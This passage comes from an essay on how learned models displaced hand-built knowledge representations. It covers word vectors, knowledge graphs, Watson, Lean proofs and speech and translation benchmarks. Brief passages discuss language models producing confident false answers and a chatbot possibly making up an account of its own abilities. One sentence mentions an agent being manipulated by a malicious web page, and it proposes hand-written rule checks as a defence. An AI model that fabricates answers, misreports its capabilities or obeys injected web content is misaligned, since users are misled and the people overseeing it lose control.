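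Later methods learn the numbers instead of counting. A program gives each word a vector of a few hundred random numbers and uses the vectors to predict which words appear nearby. After each attempt, it adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual neighbours more probable. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that vectors learned this way captured relations between words as well as similarities. For example, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Rome". The vectors had something close to a common direction from countries to their capitals, though nobody had given the program a "capital of" relation and a triple for each country, as the builders of an ontology would.

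Word vectors were still a very limited store of facts. Each word had a single vector, so "HP" was a blend of the computer company and the drilling firm. A direction that worked for well-known capitals might fail for those of small countries, and a user could not tell from the vectors where it stopped being reliable.

### Predicting the next word

Neural language models start from word vectors and add a network that combines them. If the training text contains "The capital of Italy is Rome", the program learns from that sentence in five steps.

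1. It looks up the vectors for "The capital of Italy is".
2. The network combines them into a single vector that represents the whole context. In a transformer, each word's vector changes according to the words before it, so "HP" after "drilling" ends up different from "HP" after "printer".
3. The network computes a score for every word in the vocabulary as the possible next word, and converts the scores into probabilities.
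4. The program compares these with the word that actually follows. The penalty is −ln P(Rome). If the network gave "Rome" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is 3.9, and at 0.5 it would be 0.7.
5. The program calculates how the penalty depends on each parameter and changes all of them slightly to reduce it.

The conversion in step 3 uses the formula

P(word) = exp(score of word) / sum of exp(score) over all words

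One sentence changes the parameters very little, but the web also contains "Rome, the Italian capital" and "Italy's government in Rome", and all of these adjust the same parameters. A network that merely memorised the sentences would still do badly on a new wording. The network can instead reduce the penalty on all of them by encoding the connection between Italy and Rome in a form that applies to many different sentences. Next-word prediction makes an exercise of every word, including words that state facts, whereas the text that Banko and Brill used supplied an exercise only where "then" or "than" occurred.

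No single parameter holds the fact about Rome, so an editor cannot simply find and correct it as they could in a set of triples. The network also keeps no record of which page a fact came from or when it was true.

The more elaborate networks needed a lot of text to be useful. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) shows how neural translation compared with the older phrase-based method, a descendant of IBM's models, as the amount of translated text doubled ten times. The table gives BLEU scores.

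| Share of the training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1/32 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 1/16 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 1/2 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| All | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

Neural translation gained almost three points on average each time the training text doubled, while the plain phrase-based system gained a little over one. With the smallest amount of text, neural translation was practically useless. A researcher who tested both on a small collection would have rejected the method that later won, which is the mistake Banko and Brill had warned about.

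### What language models recall and what they make up

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace a hand-built store of facts. They turned triples, many from Wikidata, into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and gave these to BERT, a Google model that had learned by filling in missing words. On 41 kinds of relation from Wikidata, BERT's top-ranked answer was correct about 32% of the time. A system designed to extract triples from text scored about 34%, with help matching names to the right entities. On one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, BERT was correct about three quarters of the time.

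BERT got two answers in three wrong, which would disqualify any database. But it almost matched a system built to answer factual questions, even though nobody had trained it to do so. The test was easier than it looks, because every answer was a single word and some could be guessed. For example, a model can often guess from an Italian-sounding name that a person's native language is Italian, without having any information about that person.

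Models have since become far larger and recall much more, but they also produce false answers that read just like true ones. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained why some of these errors are to be expected, using an argument that goes back to the zero-count problem. Good–Turing smoothing, a method from the 1950s, uses the number of items that occur exactly once in a text to estimate how often new text will contain unseen items. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided it answers every question.

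Later training partly determines whether a model answers when it should not. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns, on average, 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. In September 2025, OpenAI published the following comparison of two small models, which had to answer short factual questions from memory.

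| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models recalled nearly the same number of facts, but the older one gave almost three times as many false answers. Much stronger models have replaced both, so the percentages are a poor guide to accuracy in late 2026. They do show that recall and fabrication can vary separately, which a single accuracy score does not show.

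When a triple is missing, a reasoner derives nothing and its user at least discovers the gap, whereas a language model that lacks the same fact may produce a fluent guess. This would be a serious fault if Lucy's agent relied on memory. The fact that Hartman accepts Plan P may appear on only one page of the web, and it may have changed since training, so it is much safer for the agent to read the clinic's page. Language models helped achieve the goal of the Semantic Web mainly because they could interpret pages they had never seen. The facts they had memorised were less important for tasks such as booking an appointment.

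### The price of another doubling

If accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the data, the cost of that data determines how accurate a method can become. Banko and Brill estimated that having people check the part-of-speech label on every word of a billion-word collection would cost $15 million, at an average of 5.5 seconds a word and $10 an hour. The next doubling would cost another $15 million and the one after that $30 million, for about the same gain each time. They hoped that better tools could make checking far cheaper, but even at a lower price per word, each doubling would cost twice as much as the one before.

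Using text that people have already written for their own purposes avoids the expense of labelling. Canada paid translators because it needed its parliamentary proceedings translated, and IBM could use the translations without hiring any translators. Doubling the amount of text mostly added computing costs, which were falling. Brown and colleagues recalled that Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation in 1949, when the most advanced computers were comparable to a digital watch of the 1990s. By 1993 their training program ran in less than 100 megabytes of memory, which had seemed extravagant a few years earlier but was now affordable in a personal workstation.

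If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $310,000 in ten years. Project Halo's $10,000 a page paid mostly for skilled labour, which does not get cheaper at that rate. Developers of language models later spent far more in total because they bought much more computation as its price fell, but each dollar bought more than it had the year before.

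Statistical methods still relied on some human labour. Companies now pay people to write and rate answers for language models, and many authors object to the use of their work without permission or payment. Text that people wrote for other purposes also cannot supply everything a system needs. It includes billions of sentences about physical therapy, but not Hartman's free appointments for next Tuesday.

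## Knowledge graphs and what survived of the hand-built approach

Hartman's free appointments are stored in the clinic's booking database, in tables that someone designed by hand. Structured data of this kind outlived the Semantic Web boom, and its largest collections are knowledge graphs. The people who built them still stored facts as triples but stopped waiting for publishers to annotate their pages. They converted existing tables, recruited volunteers, or wrote programs to extract facts from the web.

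DBpedia, which began in 2007, uses a program to convert Wikipedia's infoboxes, the lists of labels and values beside many articles, into triples. If the infobox for a town gives its population as 30,000, the program writes (Town, has population, 30,000). Some infoboxes use the label "birthplace" and others "place of birth", so volunteers map each label to a relation in a shared ontology. One mapping can serve thousands of articles, so this takes far less work per fact than annotating pages one at a time. The April 2016 release held about 9.5 billion triples.

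Freebase, also from 2007, let volunteers enter facts directly and added data from existing databases. Google bought the company behind it in 2010 and launched its own Knowledge Graph two years later. A search for Kofi Annan now showed a panel of facts beside the results, with a link to a similar panel about his wife. According to Scherp and colleagues, the launch brought the term "knowledge graph" into wide use. Google later closed Freebase. Wikidata, which volunteers also edit, became the main open alternative.

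Volunteers describe famous things well but most other things badly. In October 2013, Freebase lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it and a nationality for 75%.

### One triple in Google's Knowledge Vault

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a Google system designed to fill such gaps automatically. The system ran four extractors over the web and estimated the probability that each resulting triple was true.

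| What the extractor read | Candidate triples | Triples with a probability of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of web pages | 1.2 billion | 94 million |
| Sentences | 330 million | 7.1 million |
| Tables | 9.4 million | 590,000 |
| Publishers' annotations | 140 million | 250,000 |

Annotations supplied very little to Knowledge Vault, partly because the team used only 14 relations from them, mostly about people. Many annotations on the web described products and events, which Knowledge Vault did not store.

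One candidate was (Barry Richter, studied at, University of Wisconsin–Madison). Richter is an ice hockey player, and the system processed the triple as follows.

1. It matched the names in the text to Freebase's identifiers for the player and the university.
2. The sentence extractor found two indirect statements on different sites. One said that Richter accepted a scholarship to the University of Wisconsin and played there for four years. The other mentioned Richter among some "former UW teammates".
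3. For each extractor, the system computed the average confidence score and the square root of the number of sites, here √2, or about 1.4. The square root stops very common claims from dominating. A classifier for this relation turned these numbers into a probability of 0.14.
4. Other models estimated how plausible the triple was from Freebase alone, which recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison. One of these models had learned that people often study where others from their birthplace studied. That pattern is right only about one time in ten, but it applies to many people.
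5. A final classifier combined the evidence from the web with the evidence from Freebase and gave a probability of 0.61.

The odds went from about six to one against the triple to about three to two in favour, a probability of about 0.6. This was still well below the 0.9 the team required of a "confident fact", although the scholarship sentence alone would convince most human readers.

The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the triples rated 0.9 were correct. But "correct" mostly meant consistent with Freebase. If Freebase listed a birthplace for someone, the team counted any other birthplace as false, and if it listed none, they left the triple out of the test. They also had people judge a sample. The system ranked a random true triple above a random false one 96% of the time by Freebase's labels, but only 87% of the time by the human labels.

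Knowledge Vault produced 271 million high-confidence facts, about a third of which were new to Freebase, but they were too unreliable for Google's main product. In the talk *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong (2014) said the Knowledge Graph needed 99% accuracy. If even 5% of the high-confidence facts were wrong, Google would have added more than 13 million errors.

The hand-built part was still essential. Freebase supplied the identifiers, the list of relations, the training examples and the background facts that raised confidence in the Richter triple. People had written a few hundred million facts, and programs used them to learn to extract more from the rest of the web.

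### Watson found its answers in text

IBM's Watson also combined the two kinds of source, and its developers measured what each contributed. Watson played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants lose money for wrong answers. David Ferrucci, who led the project, recalls that Watson beat two human champions on 14 January 2011 (Ferrucci 2013).

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) uses the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to explain part of the method.

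1. Watson analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it needed.
2. It searched its text and databases and collected several hundred candidates, including Nixon.
3. A quick filter reduced these to about 100.
4. Watson searched again with each candidate added to the query, and found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".
5. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. Programs that counted matching words would rate Ford and Nixon almost equally. One that compared grammatical structure preferred Nixon, because the clue asks who received the pardon.
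6. A model trained on old clues with known answers weighed the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated the chance that the best one was right. Watson used this estimate in deciding whether to press the buzzer.

If Watson did not find the right answer in step 2, it could not choose it later. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, measured how often each kind of search included the right answer among its candidates, using 3,344 clues that were new to the system.

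| Search method | Clues for which it found the right answer |
|---|---|
| Looking up a relation in databases such as DBpedia | 3.53% |
| Searching for whole documents | 74.43% |
| Searching for short passages | 79.40% |
| All methods together | 87.17% |

The databases did poorly mainly because Watson had to translate part of the clue into a formal query first. The team wrote rules to recognise the most common relations, such as who acted in which film. These relations appeared in about 11% of clues. Watson recognised about 60% of them, matched the names correctly about 80% of the time, and had the necessary facts about 80% of the time. The expected success rate was therefore

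0.11 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 4%

which is close to the measured figure. A larger database would have improved only the last factor. Even with every fact available, the rate would have been about 5%.

A fixed list of answer types would not have worked well either. *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing* reports that about one clue in eight introduced a type the developers had not seen before, no matter how many clues they had already examined. One clue about castling in chess asked for a "maneuver", a type few ontology builders would have thought to include.

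The 3.53% understates what structured data did for Watson, because the scoring programs also used it to check candidate answers. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. Dates of birth ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple text search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported a border dispute, but geographical data helped Watson choose Argentina. In an earlier comparison, Ferrucci and colleagues found that a system using only text answered more clues correctly overall, while one using only databases was better at estimating whether its answers were right.

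### What people still use, and what it is worth

In their 2026 paper, Hogan and colleagues list many surviving uses of Semantic Web technology.

| In use in 2026 | Scale | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Over 100 million entities, with links to more than 10,000 outside identifier schemes | Fills infoboxes and connects articles across languages in Wikipedia |
| Biomedical ontologies | Hundreds that work together | Standardise terms for diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms |
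| Schema.org annotations | On about half of web pages | Supply details for search results |
| Company knowledge graphs | Firms from Amazon to Zillow | Connect data from different departments |
| RDFox, a store of triples that also applies rules | Every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone | Runs a knowledge graph about the phone's owner |

People clearly use the things on this list, but the list shows little about how much worse they would do without them. The evidence on that varies a great deal.

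The best surviving example of the hand-built approach comes from medicine. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a hand-built hierarchy of symptoms and other abnormalities. A program called Exomiser uses it to compare a patient's symptoms with those of known genetic diseases, and ranks the patient's genetic variants by how likely each is to be the cause. In 2020, Valentina Cipriani and colleagues tested Exomiser on 134 patients with rare eye diseases whose diagnoses were already known. It ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases when given the symptoms, and in 3% without them. This comparison measures the combined value of the symptoms and the ontology, since doctors could also have described the symptoms in plain text. In 2020, though, few programs could have used such a description nearly as well.

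Evidence for schema.org is weaker. Google publishes success stories. In one, the film review site Rotten Tomatoes measured a 25% higher click-through rate on annotated pages than on unannotated ones. The site may have annotated its more popular pages first, which would produce a difference even if annotation had no effect.

Companies rarely publish evaluations of their knowledge graphs, but in 2023 Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, which sells knowledge graph software, tested how well GPT-4 answered questions from an insurance database. It was right 16% of the time when it queried the database directly and 54% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. In a follow-up, a program checked each query against the ontology and sent any errors back to the model, which raised accuracy to 72%. The result favours the company's own product, and the graph contained explanations of the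 data that the database lacked, so a few pages of ordinary documentation might have closed some of the gap. The gain from checking is harder to dismiss, because it came from using the ontology's rules to catch mistakes.

### Retrieval from text and from graphs

Language models can also use a graph to find text. In ordinary retrieval, a program splits documents into passages and represents each as a vector. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's and gives them to the model along with the question.

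Retrieving passages by their similarity to the question can fail when the answer depends on two documents. Suppose Lucy asks which nearby clinics have a therapist who accepts Plan P. The insurer's page lists Hartman as accepting it, and Clinic A's page lists Hartman as working there but doesn't mention the plan. A similarity search may find only the insurer's page. In graph retrieval, a language model first extracts triples such as (Hartman, accepts, Plan P) and (Hartman, works at, Clinic A). The program can then start at Plan P, follow the links through Hartman to Clinic A, and retrieve both pages.

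In 2024, Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft tested their GraphRAG system, which groups related entities and has a language model summarise each group. They asked it broad questions about collections of around a million words. Another language model compared its answers with those from ordinary retrieval and judged GraphRAG's more comprehensive at least 72% of the time. A year later, Haoyu Han and colleagues found that swapping the order in which the judge read the two answers could change such verdicts. They also found that, on questions with definite answers, ordinary retrieval did better when one passage was enough and graph retrieval did better when the answer required several steps.

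Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared several systems in 2025, including their own HippoRAG 2, which combines vectors with a graph. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely each answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Questions | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (mostly one step) | 62 | 47 | 63 |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 46 | 39 | 49 |
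| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several steps) | 62 | 59 | 71 |
| HotpotQA (two steps) | 75 | 69 | 76 |

GraphRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval on all four sets, though its designers built it for broad summaries rather than short answers. HippoRAG 2 did better than ordinary retrieval on all four, but by a large margin on only one. A graph can therefore help with questions that join facts from several documents, but a model has to process every document in advance. Without a graph, an agent that searches repeatedly could also find Hartman's name on the insurer's page and then search for Hartman.

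The graphs in these systems also differ greatly from the 2001 plan. Nobody annotates the pages, a model writes the triples, and few of the systems use a reasoner. Models can now write ontologies as well. In 2025, Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview descriptions of what an ontology should cover and questions it should be able to answer. The model produced better ontologies than novice engineers did, although the quality of its work varied and some mistakes recurred. This greatly reduces the work of writing a first draft, but an expert still has to find the mistakes.

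Some claims about these combinations have little evidence behind them. Scherp and colleagues report, as an example of progress, that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write and run queries in SPARQL, the standard language for querying triples. Their evidence is a January 2024 conversation in which they asked the chatbot whether and how it had access to DBpedia, and requested an example. This is poor evidence because the chatbot could have made up both the description of its abilities and the example.

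### Lean and the checking of proofs

Formal language has been far more valuable in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs that a computer checks. Since 2017, volunteers have built Mathlib, a shared Lean library that by 2025 contained more than 200,000 theorems and the definitions they depend on. Mathlib resembles an ontology in that people have agreed on precise meanings for many terms and on how those terms relate.

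Suppose a language model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some whole number r. The two numbers are therefore r + r and s + s, and the model must find a number t for which their sum equals t + t. If it proposes r + s, Lean checks that

(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

and accepts the proof. If it proposes r × s, Lean rejects it. A wrong guess wastes only some computing time, so a model that is often wrong can still produce a proof that is certainly right.

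On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

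A comparatively small program checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote it, so people did not need to read the 17 million lines, which no group could have done in a day. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but experts can do this by reading it because it is far shorter than the proof.

The 2001 article predicted that programs would send one another proofs to check, and Lean is probably the clearest success of that idea. It also avoids most of what went wrong on the web. Maintainers review every addition to Mathlib, so a careless publisher cannot insert a contradiction. Mathematical definitions, such as that of an even number, do not go out of date. A Semantic Web reasoner had to find proofs as well as check them. Lean mostly has to check them, which is much easier, and the learned model now does most of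 the finding.

### An essential part or a convenience

Hogan and colleagues want agents to have a similar division of labour. They use AI's old distinction between "neats", who prefer elegant and general formal methods, and "scruffies", who combine whatever works. They consider the 2001 article mostly neat, but now expect the best agents to be scruffy, with both learned and symbolic parts. Lassila and Hendler helped write that article, so this concession deserves more weight than the same opinion from a lifelong critic. Hogan and colleagues are also right that a good plan does not settle whether an agent had permission to carry it out. They suggest formal rules about what an agent must and must not do, which websites could recognise and respect.

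However, the paper contains no experiment showing that such a mixture works better. According to the paper, many of the pieces exist, including graph retrieval, access controls and digital credentials, but nobody has put them together.

A sceptic could reply that the formal part is only a convenience. If a model can extract the triples from the insurer's page, storing them in a graph saves time but adds no knowledge. The retrieval tests give this view some support, since ordinary text search came close to the best graph system on three of the four sets. So does Watson, which found most of its answers in text.

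The view fails for Lean, where the formal language provides a guarantee that more reading could not. Whether agents can get a similar guarantee depends on what they need to check. Suppose Lucy forbids her agent to spend more than $200 or to send her mother's diagnosis to anyone but a doctor. A simple program can check each payment and message against those rules before it goes out, and the program will work equally well whether the agent is honest, confused or manipulated by a malicious web page. Such rules are worth writing by hand because there are few of them and a violation could be harmful.

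The same program could not establish that Hartman still accepts Plan P, because somebody or something has to ask the clinic. A proof in Lean starts from definitions that people have agreed on. Lucy's agent relies on claims on web pages, and if one of them is false, the agent can reason validly and still send her mother to the wrong clinic.

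## What shared benchmarks showed, and when

When the *Scientific American* article appeared in 2001, speech researchers had been comparing rival methods on shared tests for fourteen years, and translation researchers for nine. The public scores were some of the best evidence available to forecasters on how learning from data compared with writing rules by hand.

### One dataset and one score

These tests used what researchers call the common-task method. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) recounts how DARPA introduced it in the 1980s to overcome obstacles in speech recognition and machine translation.

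1. An organiser collects examples with known answers, publishes most of them for training and keeps the rest secret.
2. Rival teams build whatever kind of system they like.
3. The organiser releases the secret examples without their answers, and each team returns its system's output.
4. The organiser scores every team's output by the same rule.
5. The teams meet and explain how their systems work, and the next round begins.

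The test data is secret, so a team cannot memorise the answers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA as the method's main promoters. Wayne had little choice, because an AI boom had just collapsed. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests began as a guard against fraud but also turned out to be a very good way for teams to learn from one another.

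### Speech recognition from 1987

Speech tests use the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's output with the words actually spoken, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and computes

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

Suppose a receptionist says "Hartman can see you on Monday at ten" and the system writes "Heart man can see you Monday at ten". It has replaced "Hartman" with "Heart", inserted "man" and dropped "on". That is three errors for eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5%. Every error counts the same, although only the damage to the therapist's name would matter for Lucy's agent.

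In DARPA's first test, in March 1987, systems had to transcribe sentences read aloud about managing naval resources, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes how the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, chose the recordings and later wrote shared scoring software. The scoring also needed negotiation. For example, the official word list treated "San Diego" as one word, while a system from BBN, a research company, treated it as two.

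Carnegie Mellon University first tested ANGEL, a system that relied heavily on experts' knowledge of speech sounds. By April 1988 the university was reporting results for SPHINX, which used hidden Markov models. These models represent each speech sound as a series of states, with probabilities that a program estimates from recordings. People still had to transcribe the recordings and list each word's pronunciation, but they didn't have to mark where one sound ended and the next began.

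*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) reports that hidden Markov models outperformed other approaches soon after DARPA's speech programme began in 1984. The teams took new tests every six to nine months and copied whatever had worked, and the word error rate fell by a factor of five in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz worked at BBN, an early user of these models, but their claim is easy to believe because dozens of laboratories worldwide had adopted the models by then.

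Knowledge of language still helped. Phoneticians know that a vowel sounds different after an "r" than after a "w", and using a separate model of each sound for each pair of neighbouring sounds cut errors by about half. Researchers chose which distinctions the model could make and estimated its parameters from recordings.

The scores also depended on how the organisers set up the test. Huang, Alleva and colleagues (1990) reported in *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* that SPHINX's error rate in June 1990 was 4.3% with a list of which words could follow which, and 19.9% without it. Quadrupling the training speech halved the error rate on the naval sentences, but the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. Doubling the training speech made no significant difference on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Lippmann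 (1997) found in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that machines still often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of read speech.

By the early 1990s the speech results showed convincingly that learned models did better than the alternatives, though not that they were good enough for ordinary use.

### IBM against Systran

Translation was a harder test for statistical methods because rule-based systems were already on sale. Systran, a commercial French-English system that some considered the best in the world, had benefited from years of development. IBM's experimental system, Candide, was built on the translation models that Brown and colleagues had trained on Canadian parliamentary debates.

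*Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes DARPA's first comparison of machine translation systems, in 1992. Professionals translated English newspaper articles into French and the other source languages, and the systems translated them back into English. This made it impossible to tell whether the system or the professional had introduced a mistake. A panel of translators also graded the output, but the panel was hard to assemble and its members had difficulty agreeing.

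In 1993 the organisers instead used 22 original French texts, 14 about mergers and acquisitions and eight about general news. Eleven English speakers gave three kinds of judgement.

- For fluency, they rated how well formed each English sentence was, from one to five.
- For adequacy, they rated how much of the meaning of each fragment of a professional translation appeared in the system's version, again from one to five.
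- For comprehension, they answered questions about each article using only the system's version.

The table shows results from *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 1992 results, the organisers rescored old output with the new methods.

| Measure | Systran 1992 | Candide 1992 | Systran 1993 | Candide 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
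| Fluency | 0.466 | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Adequacy | 0.686 | 0.575 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| Comprehension | – | – | 0.813 | 0.729 |

Candide wrote slightly better English, but readers learned more from Systran's translations. This is roughly what one would expect from the noisy-channel formula, because its language model, trained on a great deal of English, favours sentences that sound right. The test texts were also unlike the parliamentary debates that had supplied most of Candide's training data. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that in IBM's own tests on short sentences from those debates, Candide translated 45 out of 100 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993.

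In January 1994 a commercial system called XLT beat Candide on all three measures, scoring 0.786 for adequacy against Candide's 0.638. Candide's adequacy score was lower than in 1993, but the system had not necessarily got worse, because the scale had changed. Formulas in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) show that the lowest rating now counted as 0 instead of 0.2. On the old scale, Candide's 0.638 would be about 0.71, a little higher than its 1993 score.

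A forecaster who looked only at the 1994 ranking would have favoured hand-written rules. But Systran's lead over IBM's Candide in adequacy had shrunk from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year, although two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. Stronger evidence for IBM's approach was that a five-year-old research project had come close to an established product at all. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, two of Candide's principal researchers, had by then left IBM for the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, so they were no longer there to build on its progress.

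### Four ways to translate a conversation about appointments

Verbmobil, a project funded by the German government, came much closer to a controlled experiment. Its software was supposed to let a German speaker and an English speaker arrange meetings and trips together, each speaking their own language. The project built four methods of translation into the same system.

The University of Hamburg ran the final evaluation in spring 2000. Pairs of people talked entirely through the system, and human evaluators judged whether each translation was approximately correct, paying attention to details such as dates and places. They judged 5,069 turns translated from German and 4,136 from English. *The RWTH System for Statistical Translation of Spoken Dialogues* (Ney, Och and Vogel, 2001) gives the results.

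| Module | How it translated | Translations judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic transfer | Hand-written grammars and rules for converting one language into the other | 62% |
| Dialogue act | Sorted each sentence into one of a few patterns and filled in the details | 60% |
| Example-based | Looked for the most similar sentence in a collection of translations | 52% |
| Statistical | Learned phrase pairs and word order from the same kind of collection | 29% |

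All four modules received output from speech recognisers that got about a quarter of the words wrong. A hand-written grammar is designed for grammatical sentences, whereas the statistical module could find a probable translation for almost anything. It needed only about 58,000 sentence pairs, though its builders also added some 13,000 word pairs from an online dictionary, as well as rules for names, numbers and dates.

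Ney and colleagues built the winning module, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they did not run the evaluation. More seriously, the evaluators counted a missing translation as wrong. The transfer module sometimes produced nothing, while the statistical one always produced something, and a user may be better off with no translation than with a misleading one. The other modules also helped where the statistical one failed. When people picked the best translation for each turn, 88% of translations from German and 86% of those from English were approximately correct, compared with 71% for the statistical module alone.

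Even so, the statistical module made about half as many errors as the transfer module in a task full of dates, places and appointments. The language was similar to what Lucy's agent would have to handle, but the task did not involve checking a diary or booking anything.

### The evidence in 2001

A forecaster in 2001 should have been almost certain that learned models would continue to dominate speech recognition. Translation was less settled. Commercial systems had won the tests on written news in 1993 and 1994, while the statistical method had won the Verbmobil test, which used short spoken sentences in a narrow domain. The Verbmobil test was newer and better controlled, so the evidence favoured learning, but a cautious forecaster could still have doubted that learned translation would work for newspapers.

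None of these tests involved an agent or an ontology. Sparck Jones (2001) warned in *Automatic language and information processing*, a review of the DARPA tests, that such laboratory evaluations made very strong assumptions. A good score showed that a system had done the organiser's version of a task, which might differ from what people needed. The warning also applied to anyone who took the speech results as evidence against the Semantic Web.

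### Google's victory in 2005

From 2001, NIST held an annual translation test that mostly replaced human judges with BLEU. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the proportion of word sequences in a system's translation that also occur in human translations. It averages the four proportions so that a single low one sharply reduces the score, and it penalizes translations that are too short. In the example below, the human translation is "the therapist can see you on Monday".

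| Length of run | Matches in "the therapist sees you on Monday" | Matches in "the therapist cannot see you on Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Two words | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Three words | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Four words | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

The translation that reverses the meaning scores higher at every length. Such errors tend to even out over a whole test, and according to NIST (2005), BLEU generally ranked systems in the same order as human assessors did. BLEU took almost no effort to compute, so researchers could measure every change they made to a system.

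For the 2005 test, the teams translated 100 news articles from Arabic and 100 from Chinese, and NIST compared each translation with four human translations of the same article. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for teams that used the same pool of training data.

| Team | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| University of Southern California | 46.6 | 30.7 |
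| IBM | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| University of Edinburgh | 39.7 | 25.1 |
| Systran | 10.8 | 14.7 |

Franz Och, who had helped build Verbmobil's statistical module, was now at Google. Google also came first in both tracks that allowed any public data, although the wider choice of data changed its scores by less than a quarter of a point.

Edinburgh's result may have been even more informative than Google's. Its group was new, and Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues report in *Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation* that they adapted an existing statistical system from MIT in two months. Under NIST's plan, the test was free and open to all interested researchers, and participants had to discuss their findings at a workshop. A small team could therefore start with the previous year's methods and shared data, whereas a team using hand-written rules had to write them first.

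BLEU exaggerated Systran's defeat, however. It rewards a system for choosing the same words as human translators, which is close to what a statistical system learns to do. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn of Edinburgh showed that BLEU greatly underestimated Systran's quality in a separate test on French. They also noted that the Arabic entry that human judges ranked first in 2005 came sixth by BLEU. People who knew no Arabic had improved that entry's English by choosing among phrases the system suggested.

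Researchers responded by changing the test. Koehn (2009), an organiser of another annual translation contest, told participants that the official measure was human ranking and that automatic scores for rule-based systems were there only for comparison. The judges still ranked rule-based systems among the best for some language pairs, including English to German. By 2010, statistical methods clearly led in research but had not displaced hand-written rules everywhere.

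### The Semantic Web's own tests

Semantic Web researchers had shared benchmarks too. Yuanbo Guo, Zhengxiang Pan and Jeff Heflin introduced the most widely used one, the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), in 2004. A program generates any number of triples about imaginary universities, and the system under test loads them and answers 14 queries. The benchmark measures how long this takes and whether the answers are complete and correct.

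Some queries require reasoning. For example, the data doesn't label graduate students as students, but the ontology defines a student as a person who takes a course, and graduate courses are courses. A system that only looks up everyone labelled "student" therefore misses the graduate students.

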